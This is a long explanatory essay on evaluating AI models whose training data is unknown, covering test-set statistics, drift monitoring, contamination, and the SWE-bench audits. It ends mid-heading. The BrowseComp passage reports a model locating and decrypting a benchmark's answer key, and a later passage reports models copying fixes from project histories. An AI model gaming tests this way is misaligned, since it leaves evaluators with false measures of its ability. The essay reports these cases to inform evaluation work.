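# Evaluating and monitoring AI models whose training data is unknown

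## How held-out tests, shift analysis and drift alarms work, and what they assume

Evaluating a machine learning model means estimating how well it will do on cases outside its training data. Monitoring means checking, after release, whether that estimate still holds. For most of the field's history, practitioners did both with one routine. They scored the model on labelled examples held back from training, compared the training data with the data the model would face in use, and set an alarm to go off if the two drifted apart. The routine developed around models with a single job, such as sorting spam from ordinary mail or predicting which borrowers would default, built by teams that had collected the training data themselves. But people use large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, for almost anything, and the developers usually keep the training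 data to themselves. How much of the routine still works for these models depends on what each part of it assumes.

### Scoring a model on data kept out of training

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, sums up held-out testing as "one simple trick", which is to split the data in two, train on one part and test on the other. The method assumes that each pair of an input $x$ (such as a student's homework grades) and a label $y$ (whether the student passed the exam) is an independent draw from one fixed distribution $p(x, y)$. This must hold for the training set, the test set and any future data, such as next year's class. The distribution itself can be unknown.

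Under that assumption, the model has a true error, its average rate of mistakes over the whole distribution, and a test error, its rate of mistakes on the $n$ items in the test set. The test error is an unbiased estimate of the true error as long as the test items had no part in making the model. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that replacing a test item with a fresh draw leaves the model unchanged, so the test error stays the same on average, whereas replacing a training item may produce a different model. An extreme case is the nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a new case by copying the label of the closest training example. Its error on its own training data is zero because every training example is its own closest neighbour, so that error is useless for predicting how often the rule will be wrong on new cases.

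How far can luck push the test error away from the true error? Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, sets a limit:

$$\Pr\big(|\text{test error} - \text{true error}| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve, which gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(40)/2n}$. With 1,000 items, that is $\sqrt{3.689/2000} \approx 0.043$, or about plus or minus 4.3 percentage points. If a model gets 80% of the items right, its true accuracy lies between 75.7% and 84.3%, at that level of confidence. The usual normal approximation would give a margin of about 2.5 points here. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it holds for every distribution and every sample size. The number of items needed rises quickly with the precision required. Using the same formula, *Quantitative Overfitting Management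 for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives 185 items for a 10-point margin at 95% confidence and 26,492 for a one-point margin at 99% confidence.

The bound places no conditions on the model's size, architecture or training method. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives it by first fixing one classifier, so that its errors on the test items count as independent draws. The bound requires only that the test items are drawn independently from the distribution that matters and that nobody has used them to build or choose the model.

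Dependence between test questions is easy to overlook. For example, suppose a reading test has 1,000 questions about 50 passages. If a model tends to get all the questions on a passage right or all of them wrong, the test is closer to one with 50 independent questions, which has a margin of error of about 19 points.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that when a team scores many models on one test set and keeps the winner, the winner's test error comes out too low, sometimes by a lot. If the team had fixed 100 candidates in advance, it could divide the 5% risk among them, and the margin on 1,000 items would grow from 4.3 to about 6.4 points, which is tolerable. That correction stops working once people design new models in response to earlier scores. A test set that has guided a choice between methods no longer gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen one, even if it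 is still labelled a test set.

Statisticians prescribed keeping test sets locked away, but for decades practitioners put theirs on the internet and reused them. Hardt describes this history in *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and notes that more than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Rankings survived this reuse better than theory gave reason to expect. The ranking of popular models on CIFAR-10 largely matched their ranking on the much bigger ImageNet collection, although absolute accuracies did not carry over from one dataset to another. But the builders of those models knew which images were for training and which were for testing.

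### Three kinds of shift

A test score estimates performance on cases from the distribution that supplied the test. Deployment often brings cases from a different one, and the analysis of distribution shift starts by asking which part of the distribution has changed. Any joint distribution factors in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in *Environment and Distribution Shift*, describes three kinds of change and gives an example of each. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while the rule from input to label, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs is given cartoons of them. In label shift, the mix of labels $p(y)$ changes while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but still causes the same symptoms. In concept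 shift, the rule $p(y \mid x)$ itself changes. For example, the usual name for the same soft drink differs between parts of the United States. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same scheme to large pretrained models.

Identifying the type of shift matters because the remedies differ. For covariate shift, developers can reweight each training example by the ratio $p_{\text{use}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$, so that examples resembling the new inputs count for more. They can estimate the ratio by training a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from new ones. The method fails when a new input had no chance of occurring in training, because the ratio is then infinite.

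It can also fail in more ordinary ways. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives a first-hand account of a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy volunteers were hard to find, so the start-up took blood from university students instead. The sick and healthy groups were easy to tell apart because they also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else. Those differences would not have helped with real patients, and according to the book, conventional methods were unlikely to correct the data.

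Label shift is easier to handle. Suppose a classifier's developers found on held-out data that it catches 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones. A clinic reports that the classifier now flags 41% of its patients. The share of sick patients $s$ must then satisfy $0.9s + 0.2(1 - s) = 0.41$, which gives $s = 0.3$. This estimate requires no new labels, but it assumes that sick patients still look the way they did in the held-out data.

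No comparable method exists for concept shift. If all the labels flip while the input distribution doesn't change, unlabelled data looks the same as before, so the only remedy is to collect new labels.

### Alarms for drift

Labels in deployment tend to arrive late or not at all. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted. Most monitors therefore track the inputs and the model's outputs, which are available immediately, and compare them with a reference window, a stretch of past data that represents normal conditions. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes the reference as a snapshot of either the training data or recent production data. The window can stay fixed or move forward with time. A moving window suits sudden breaks but can miss slow drift,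 because the data changes little from one week to the next. A fixed window catches slow drift, but it will eventually also raise alarms about normal seasonal changes, such as those at Christmas.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures how much two windows differ in one numeric column, such as the length of incoming messages. If 40% of messages in the reference window were under 100 words and 55% are now, the gap at that cut-off is 0.15. The test statistic is the largest such gap over all possible cut-offs. With 1,000 messages in each window, chance alone produces a statistic above roughly 0.06 only one time in twenty.

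Maximum mean discrepancy compares whole records, using a similarity score for any two data points that is high when they are close and near zero when they are far apart. It adds the average similarity between pairs within the old window to the average within the new one, then subtracts twice the average across the two. If both windows come from one distribution, cross-window pairs are as similar as the rest and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a value is large, an analyst shuffles the points between the windows many times and counts how often the shuffled data yields a value at least as high. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared both tests on image data with artificial shifts.

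Testing columns jointly takes more work than testing them one by one, but it can detect changes in the relations between them. If the link between age and income reverses while each keeps its old distribution, a column-by-column test will miss the change. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches by injecting artificial drift of known size into a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. A fast version of maximum mean discrepancy, a joint test, caught 80.4% of the strong drift with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The column-by-column Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm everywhere, whether or not there was drift. This happened because some columns behaved like identification numbers and the two windows were sampled unevenly, so the result reflects the setup more than the test itself. Maximum mean discrepancy could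 not reliably detect very weak drift (a flipped share under 0.6%).

Industry's favourite is simpler than either. The population stability index, which *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) calls the most widely used measure of its kind in credit scoring, needs only a division of the data into bins. Write $q_j$ for the share of bin $j$ in the reference window and $p_j$ for its share now:

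$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Every bin whose share has changed adds a positive amount to the index, whether the share grew or shrank. If two bins go from 50/50 to 60/40, the growing bin adds $0.1 \times \ln(1.2) \approx 0.018$ and the shrinking one adds $-0.1 \times \ln(0.8) \approx 0.022$, so the index is about 0.04. By custom, an index under 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means moderate change, and 0.25 or more means a change that calls for action, so the ten-point shift in this example counts as little change.

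*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) explains that those thresholds have no statistical basis, because the same index means different things at different sample sizes. When nothing has changed, $\frac{nm}{n+m}\text{PSI}$ follows a chi-square distribution with $r - 1$ degrees of freedom, at least in large samples, where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of observations in the two windows and $r$ is the number of bins. In the example, with 1,000 observations per window, the rescaled index is about 20, far above the 5% cut-off of 3.84, so the change is almost certainly real. With 100 per window, it is about 2, well within the range of chance, yet the customary table labels both cases "little change".

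The index can also signal a change when there is none. With ten bins and 100 observations per window, it averages about 0.18 even when the distribution has not changed, which falls in the table's range for a moderate change. This fits the simulations in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), where the index gave frequent false alarms below about 200 samples. The index is also infinite if a bin is empty in one window but not the other.

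Repeating a test makes false alarms more likely, whichever statistic it uses. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 30 independent days, even if it checks only one column. The standard fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. In the same simulations, it cut false alarms substantially but often made the tests miss real drift.

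Even with sensible windows and a calibrated threshold, an alarm does not show that the model has got worse. Suppose the two bins are short and long questions, and the model answers 90% of short ones and 70% of long ones correctly. If the mix moves from 50/50 to 60/40 in favour of short questions, accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. If it moves to 60/40 in favour of long questions, accuracy falls to 78%. The index is 0.04 in both cases because the formula does not take into account whether the answers are right. If the mix stays at 50/50 but the facts change so that every answer to a long question becomes wrong, accuracy drops to 45% and the index is zero. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) lists both limitations for input monitoring in general: it cannot detect a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, and some of the changes it does detect are harmless.

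Results on real data support this. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of a pretrained model for tables before and after shifts in 14 datasets. In seven of them, accuracy fell by less than five points or rose. On Adult Income, a census dataset, it rose from 82.0% to 91.4%. On Covertype, a forestry dataset in which the shift was a change of elevation, it fell from 90.4% to 6.9%. Nobody can compute the new error directly without labels, so Rabanser and colleagues suggest having people label the examples that look most unlike the old data and checking the model on those. Monitoring for concept drift, the kind that input statistics miss, seems rare in practice. Only two of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed do it.

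### Where known training data and a fixed task come in

A held-out test requires the training data only to guarantee that the test items are not in it. A developer who splits the data into training and test sets has this guarantee automatically. The test also requires a fixed task, so that the items come from one distribution and each answer is clearly right or wrong.

Shift analysis requires much more. Every covariate-shift weight has the density of the training inputs in its denominator, and the label-shift calculation uses error rates from held-out data with the same source as the training data. Both assume that $y$ always comes from one agreed list of labels.

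Drift monitoring requires the least of the three methods, because it can use last month's traffic as its reference. An alarm then shows only that traffic has changed since last month, and last month's traffic may already have been far from anything in the training data. Monitoring still depends on the task, because someone has to choose the columns and bins and decide whether an alarm matters. The detector can also depend on the task. The best-performing approach in *Failing Loudly* tested the outputs of a classifier that the experimenters had trained on the original data, rather than the raw images, and such a classifier requires a settled list of classes.

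Developers build a modern language model in stages that undermine both assumptions. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of mostly web text, called the pretraining corpus. The next token serves as the label, so companies can use nearly any text they can collect. Post-training then shapes the model's behavior using example answers, ratings of its outputs, and rewards for completing tasks. Finally, the company builds a product around the model by adding standing instructions, search and other tools, safety filters, and serving software. It can change any of these without changing the model's learned parameters, or weights.

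Evaluators lose knowledge of the training data at the pretraining stage. The turning point was GPT-3 in 2020, when OpenAI searched its own corpus for benchmark items by matching runs of words and found overlap. Outsiders without the corpus could not have run this check. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) describes how such overlap, called contamination, can also arise through post-training and through conversations with users after release. Hoeffding's margin does not account for contamination. It covers chance in which test items are drawn, and an item that was in the corpus is no longer a fresh draw for that model. A larger test does not help if the extra items also leaked.

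A general-purpose model has no fixed task. The same model translates contracts, writes code and answers medical questions, so no single $p(x, y)$ covers all its uses, and a request to draft a letter has no single correct $y$. Evaluators commonly average over many benchmarks instead, but the resulting rankings lose some of the stability that made rankings trustworthy. Hardt notes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the top models. The tasks also keep changing as new laws, programming interfaces and styles of prompt appear. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that keeping such a model reliable is closer to monitoring a dynamical system than to certifying a static classifier.

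People who agree on this problem disagree about how to solve it. One group wants better tests, with questions that are new, secret or freshly generated, so that no model can have trained on them. Another wants to open the training data so that anyone can check what a model was trained on. A third cares more about relevance than leaks and would test models on samples of the requests people actually make. A fourth relies mainly on monitoring after release, because no test beforehand can cover everything users will ask, and the product may change soon after the test.

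## The case for fresh, private and regenerated tests

Advocates of better tests argue that a held-out test requires only that its items be absent from the training data, whatever else the data contains. An outsider can't search a secret corpus of trillions of words, but can write 500 questions after the corpus was complete, keep 500 questions off the internet, or change the numbers in 500 old questions before each use. On this view, splitting a known dataset in two was only one way to keep test items out of training. These other methods need no help from the developer, and the same statistical methods still apply.

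### Items written after the training data

A dated test draws on a source that keeps producing new problems, such as programming contests. The evaluator records when each problem appeared and scores the model only on problems that appeared after its training cutoff, the date after which the developer says no pretraining data was collected. LiveCodeBench sorts its programming problems into time-stamped windows for this purpose (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). LiveBench applies the idea to several subjects, MathArena to new mathematics competitions, and SWE-rebench to recent bug reports from open-source software.

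Evaluators can also use the dates to check for leaks. Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems from before its cutoff and 60% of those from after it. Either the model had seen some of the older problems or the newer ones are harder. Testing a second model with a later cutoff can help distinguish these explanations. If its score holds steady across the first model's cutoff, the problems probably did not get harder at that point.

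The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad shows how useful a test with a known date can be and how soon it stops being useful. The six-problem exam took place on 21 and 22 March 2026. In April, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 97.6% on the exam. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 42.3%. Another company's model rewrote each proof in a neutral style, three models graded it, and the lowest grade counted. Two of the graders were Anthropic's own, but the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions.

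A 55-point gap on problems this new is hard to explain by memory. Still, six problems are a small sample, with a Hoeffding margin of 55 points either way. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, lists later scores on the same exam of 99.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 96.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. By then anyone could read solutions online, so these scores are weaker evidence than the first, though about as high.

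The weak point of a dated test is that it relies on the model's reported training cutoff. *Dated Data* (2024) compared developers' reported cutoffs with "effective" cutoffs, which it estimated by checking which month's version of a document a model predicts best. The two often differed drastically. One reason is that new web crawls contain a lot of old text. Another is that developers' tools for removing duplicates miss many near-copies, so older versions of a page can outnumber the current one.

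How much this matters depends on the direction of the error. If a model's knowledge ends before the declared cutoff, a test that starts at the declared cutoff is still safe, but one that starts at the earlier, measured date may not be. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which estimates cutoffs from questions about dated events, found that the reliable knowledge of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B ended in September 2023, while OpenAI had declared July 2024. When asked, the model gave September 2021. An evaluator who relied on the measured date and used problems from early 2024 could well be using problems from the training data, because a few documents can leak a test without making the model reliable on that month's news.

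Errors in the other direction also occur. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can run up to a few months past the stated date, and that some developers, such as Mistral, state no date at all. Post-training makes this worse, because it can use newer examples that a pretraining cutoff does not cover. The paper's strict solution is to use the model's release date, since most providers do not change a model's weights after releasing it under a given version name. (They may still add newer facts through the standing instructions.)

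The olympiad is a clean test of Claude Opus 4.6 under the release-date rule, because that model came out in February, before the exam. Mythos Preview doesn't meet the rule because its system card appeared the month after the exam, so readers have to rely on Anthropic's statement that training data collection had already ended. The rule also makes scores late and bases them on few items, since people have to write new problems for every new model. Two models released six months apart may then have no fresh problems in common, unless someone retests the older one.

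### Items under private custody

A test item that is never published can be used indefinitely. The owner keeps the questions and answers private, runs each model on them, and releases only the scores. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) is a recent example from programming. The company licensed private code from businesses and built ten tasks from it, such as fixing billing and calculating taxes. It tested eight combinations of a model and the software that lets it edit code. The best, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, resolved 38.8%.

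Private material is scarce, so the result is imprecise. The 640 scored runs cover only ten tasks, with eight runs per task for each of the eight combinations. Hoeffding's margin, calculated from the ten tasks because repeated runs of one task are not independent draws, is 43 points. The ranking of the combinations is somewhat more reliable than this margin suggests, because all of them were tested on the same tasks.

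A private test also loses at least some of its privacy the first time someone uses it. Most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so the evaluator has to send each question to the company under test. The company then has the question and its own model's answer, but not the reference answer or, for programming tasks, the hidden checks that decide whether a solution works. Even so, the company's staff or a stronger model could solve a maths problem, for example, and the company could add it to the next round of training. A contract can forbid this, but outsiders cannot check that the company complies. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), who built private tests for their own firm's applications, say in *Beyond Leaderboards* that such tests reduce exposure but do not guarantee that there is none.

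An evaluator can limit the damage by retiring questions after sending them to a provider, or by reserving part of the set for later models. Both measures use up questions, so the evaluator again needs a supply of new ones.

The arrangement is weakest when the company that holds the test is also the one being tested. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no results for other companies' models and did not say what the test contains. Such a score may be free of contamination, but nobody outside the company can tell what it measures.

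### Items regenerated from templates

The third mechanism is to change the original question, on the assumption that it has leaked. GSM-Symbolic, which researchers at Apple published in 2024, does this for grade-school word problems. Take the question "Mia picks 12 apples a day for 5 days and gives away 8. How many are left?" A test writer replaces the name and the three numbers with variables, writes the answer as a formula, $xy - z$, and adds conditions that keep the story sensible, such as $z < xy$. A program then fills in new values as often as needed. With 20 possible values for each number, this one question yields up to 8,000 versions. A model that has only stored the answer "52" will get nearly all of them wrong. In 2024, changing the numbers alone lowered the scores of many models, though those models are now long out of date.

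A more recent case gives the opposite result. CharXiv Reasoning asks questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic searched its own training data and found most of the benchmark's question-and-answer texts there. Its staff then rewrote 100 items by hand so that the right answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals. The leaked answers therefore seem to have made little difference, but the test can't rule out a small effect. The rewritten questions may have been slightly easier, and 100 items are too few to detect a memory effect of a few points.

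Regenerating a test requires changing its questions without changing their difficulty. Anthropic found a large fraction of the images from MMMU-Pro, a test built from university exams and textbooks, in its training data. It could rewrite too few of the questions at equal difficulty, and it left the score out of the system card.

Templates also have a deeper limit, because every version of the apple question has the same solution: multiply, then subtract. A model that learned the method from a leaked original will get all 8,000 versions right. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a study of six models on the multiple-choice test MMLU, distinguishes verbatim memory, which rewording defeats, from "distributed" memory, which is not tied to the wording and which only new material can expose. Distributed memory is not a problem if the test is meant to show only whether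 a model can do such sums. But a high score on the templates does not show that the model can solve a problem that needs a different method.

### Looking the answer up during the test

Many models now search the web as they work and can find an answer that was never in their training data, whereas everything above assumes that answers reach a model only through training. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) sorts such leaks into three levels. In the mildest, the search results include web addresses that reveal a benchmark's name or a question's identifier. In the second, the model finds text about the question that narrows the search. In the most severe, it finds a page with both the question and the answer, and only has to copy the answer.

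BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure facts online, and its published answers are encrypted. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that the model worked out which test it was taking, found the answer key and decrypted it. The effect on the score was small. In a correction to the model's system card, Anthropic lowered its best single-agent result from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more answers obtained in unintended ways. For the multi-agent version, it found 11 such answers. When Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions, the model still got eight right.

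Leakage through training may matter more on BrowseComp, whose questions are supposed to require a search. Without web access or extended reasoning, Mythos Preview correctly answered 24.0% of them. It reached some of those answers after long deduction. Among the short responses, 15.1% were correct, and Anthropic considers this the better upper bound on memorisation.

For tests that do not need the internet, cutting off access solves the problem. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how the research group runs a well-known programming test, adds another precaution. Each task's code comes with a record of all changes to it, which can include the later, human-written fix, so Epoch AI deletes everything in the record after the date of the bug report. When a test needs the web, evaluators block known pages and read transcripts afterwards. Anthropic did both for Humanity's Last Exam,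 a set of 2,500 very hard questions, and marked an answer wrong if the model had taken it from a page about the exam.

The three mechanisms differ in how well they protect a test when the model can search the web. Private questions are the safest, because there is no page to find. A regenerated question offers some protection, since the original's answer is wrong for the new version. Dated questions offer the least protection, because people post solutions to a contest soon after it ends. A model can then find a solution by searching, even if the problem is newer than its training data.

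### How SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro lost their standing

The best-documented test of these ideas comes from programming. SWE-bench (2023) consists of 2,294 items from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each item starts from an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) that the project's programmers have since resolved. The model receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check the result. Some of them failed on the old code and others passed, and the model gets credit only if all of them pass on the new code.

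Some of these items were unfair, so OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of them, with three developers to an item, and kept 500. OpenAI released the 500-item set in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024), and it became the standard measure of programming ability in model launches. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the models had stalled or the remaining tasks were faulty.

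OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) gave two reasons to drop the test. The first was faulty grading. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details that the issue never mentioned. One set of tests, for example, loads a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't describe. For example, a fix in the mathematics package SymPy had resolved three issues, but the task described only one.

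The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tasks would be more common. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500, and OpenAI did not audit the rest. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% for the whole set.

OpenAI's second reason was contamination. To test for it, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, human-written fix and tests, and 15 turns to elicit details from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed that was not in the prompt, and for the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not supplied the details itself. Given a fragment of one task's description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix had changed and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3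 Flash produced details of a task's description and fix from the task's identifier alone. These examples show that all three models had seen some of the material. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks this worked for.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had built with longer and more realistic tasks. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*, says its 1,865 tasks are divided into a public set, a held-out set and a commercial set. Companies usually quote scores from the 731 public tasks, so in practice the replacement was another public test. When OpenAI questioned models about SWE-bench Pro, leaks were rarer and milder than for SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, also used the test to track progress in *Evaluating AI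 Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

The top score on the new test's public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In mid-June 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed the test from its index of coding agents because some models had copied fixes from the projects' records of changes. Epoch AI closes this loophole on the older test. Replacing the new test with one called DeepSWE changed the order at the top, as OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73.

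OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The article is undated, but The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates it to 8 July 2026, less than five months after the endorsement. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents that could run the code reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the full set). In a parallel review, engineers working five to a task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. In one broken task, the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two.

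### Leaked answers and faulty grading

OpenAI cited both contamination and faulty tests for the February withdrawal. For the July withdrawal of SWE-bench Pro, it cited only faulty tests and reported no new evidence that models had memorised the tasks. So the problem with SWE-bench Pro was mainly grading, and secret or brand-new tasks built in the same way would have had the same problem. OpenAI traces the faults to the source material. Programmers wrote the issues and tests for colleagues who could ask questions, and a test written to confirm one particular fix is a poor way to judge all possible fixes.

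The two faults also distort scores differently. Leaks raise scores, while overly strict tests and vague instructions lower them. Tests that check too little also raise scores, because incomplete fixes pass. A single percentage combines all of these effects.

Worse, the faults interact, because faulty tasks favor memory more than sound ones do. If a hidden test requires a function name that the issue never mentions, a programmer working honestly will usually fail, but one who has seen the original fix will pass. OpenAI noticed this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. One depended on a setting called `edit_only`, and in its reasoning the model recalled that Django, a web framework, had introduced the setting in about version 4.1.

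Later scores suggest that this was not limited to one model. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, so it failed only 22 or 23 of the 500 tasks. Even if all of those were among the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers found faulty, the model passed about 60 faulty tasks. A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a LessWrong discussion, had been unsure that even the earlier model's 93.9% was possible. Similarly, a model that scores 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro fails about 144 of the 731 public tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers called broken. The engineers' main complaint about roughly 69 of the 249 was that the tests check too little, which leaves at least 36 passes to explain. The engineers may have been too strict, or the model may have guessed unstated requirements from the style of the surrounding code or remembered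 the fix, but we can't tell which from the totals.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closest to isolating the effect of memory by combining regeneration with dates. To disguise the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the code does, they reworded the issue, renamed files and functions consistently (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), shuffled the order of definitions, and rewrote the code near the bug in a different form. They checked the code changes by running the project's tests to confirm that the bug remained and that everything that had worked still did. The scores of four models, most of them small and cheap, fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming lowered them the most.

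The disguise might have lowered scores simply by making the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues applied it to SWE-rebench tasks from after the models' release. The models needed more steps, but their scores stayed about the same, which suggests that familiarity caused the drop on the older test. This does not show that the models had memorised the fixes, because knowing how Django names its files would also help. That knowledge is an advantage for a customer who works on Django, but for one with private code, the published score is several points too high.

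### The defenders' reply

Defenders of these benchmarks dispute how much memorization contributes to scores. Ofir Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, argues that early models should have done well if exposure were enough, yet scores on SWE-bench and a newer test, ProgramBench, were close to 0% at first, although the solutions were already public. This refutes the claim that public data makes a test worthless from the start. It is less persuasive about later years, when larger models can retain more of their training data and a famous benchmark's tasks have spread across many more web pages.

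Anthropic defends its benchmark scores by measuring how much memorisation affects them. For Mythos Preview, it had a model compare every proposed fix with the original and estimate the probability that the fix came from memory. The model looked for signs such as identical comments and discounted similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then dropped each task on which any of its models' fixes appeared memorised and recalculated the scores. At its reference setting, this removed 8–15% of each benchmark and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The full leads were 13 points on SWE-bench Verified and 24 on SWE-bench Pro, so most of the improvement remained. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of newer programming tasks, reports a similar check, in which successful solutions did not look like copies of the originals.

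These results support the claim that the newer model is better, but they are weaker evidence of how good it is. The filter detects near-copies, so it would miss cases where a model remembered the idea of a fix but wrote it in its own way. Anthropic also notes that Mythos Preview did about as well on the suspicious tasks as on the others, while the older models did worse on them, as one would expect if Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder tasks. Scores that exclude the suspicious tasks are not always available. In *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, ddxgz objects that Anthropic advertised 64.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and said in a footnote that its lead over Opus 4.6 held without the suspicious tasks, but did not name those tasks or give the score without them. A buyer comparing Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.5, at 58.6%, could not tell how much of the gap would remain without those tasks.

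Supporters of controlled tests see this episode as evidence for their position. Both benchmarks used public code with public fixes, and companies kept quoting their scores for months or years. OpenAI reached the same conclusion and called for tests that experts write from scratch, citing its own GDPval as an example to follow. Newer tests leave more room for improvement and spread models' scores further apart. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), for which maintainers of open-source projects wrote detailed grading criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%. Six models that had scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on the previous version now range from 23.9% to 45.5%. But the new version also has larger tasks and higher standards, so the wider spread could come from difficulty as much as from freshness.

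Keeping a test private makes its faults harder to find. OpenAI could examine SWE-bench Pro because the 731 tasks were public, and it needed five engineers per task. If a private test has the same proportion of broken tasks, only its owner can find out, and the owner may have little reason to look. Even the public SWE-bench audits are hard to check because, as Ganhotra complains, OpenAI published its conclusions without saying which tasks it had judged faulty. This left room for suspicion about its motives, and Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) reported the accusation that OpenAI had rejected the test because a rival, Grok 4.5, had just overtaken it there. The faults may be real whatever the motive, but without a list of the tasks, outsiders have to repeat the audit to know.

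## The case for opening the training data

Much of the best evidence about leaked tests comes from developers who searched their own training data. Because Anthropic could search its corpus, it found most of CharXiv's question-and-answer texts there and knew to leave out its MMMU-Pro score. Nobody outside the company can repeat those searches or run one for a benchmark that Anthropic did not check. People who want developers to open their training data see this lack of access as the main problem. A new test protects only its own questions, and only for a while, but an open corpus would let anyone check whether any test had leaked.

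Advocates of opening the training data have a stronger argument about generalisation, a model's ability to handle cases unlike its training examples. If a model solves a geometry problem written last week, it may have worked out a new approach, or it may have trained on four hundred problems with the same solution. The problem's date isn't enough to tell which. A test score gives the share of right answers but not how much the questions differed from the training examples. On this view, outsiders who can't see the training data can't check any claim that a model generalises, however well the test's owner guarded the questions.

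### What developers disclose now

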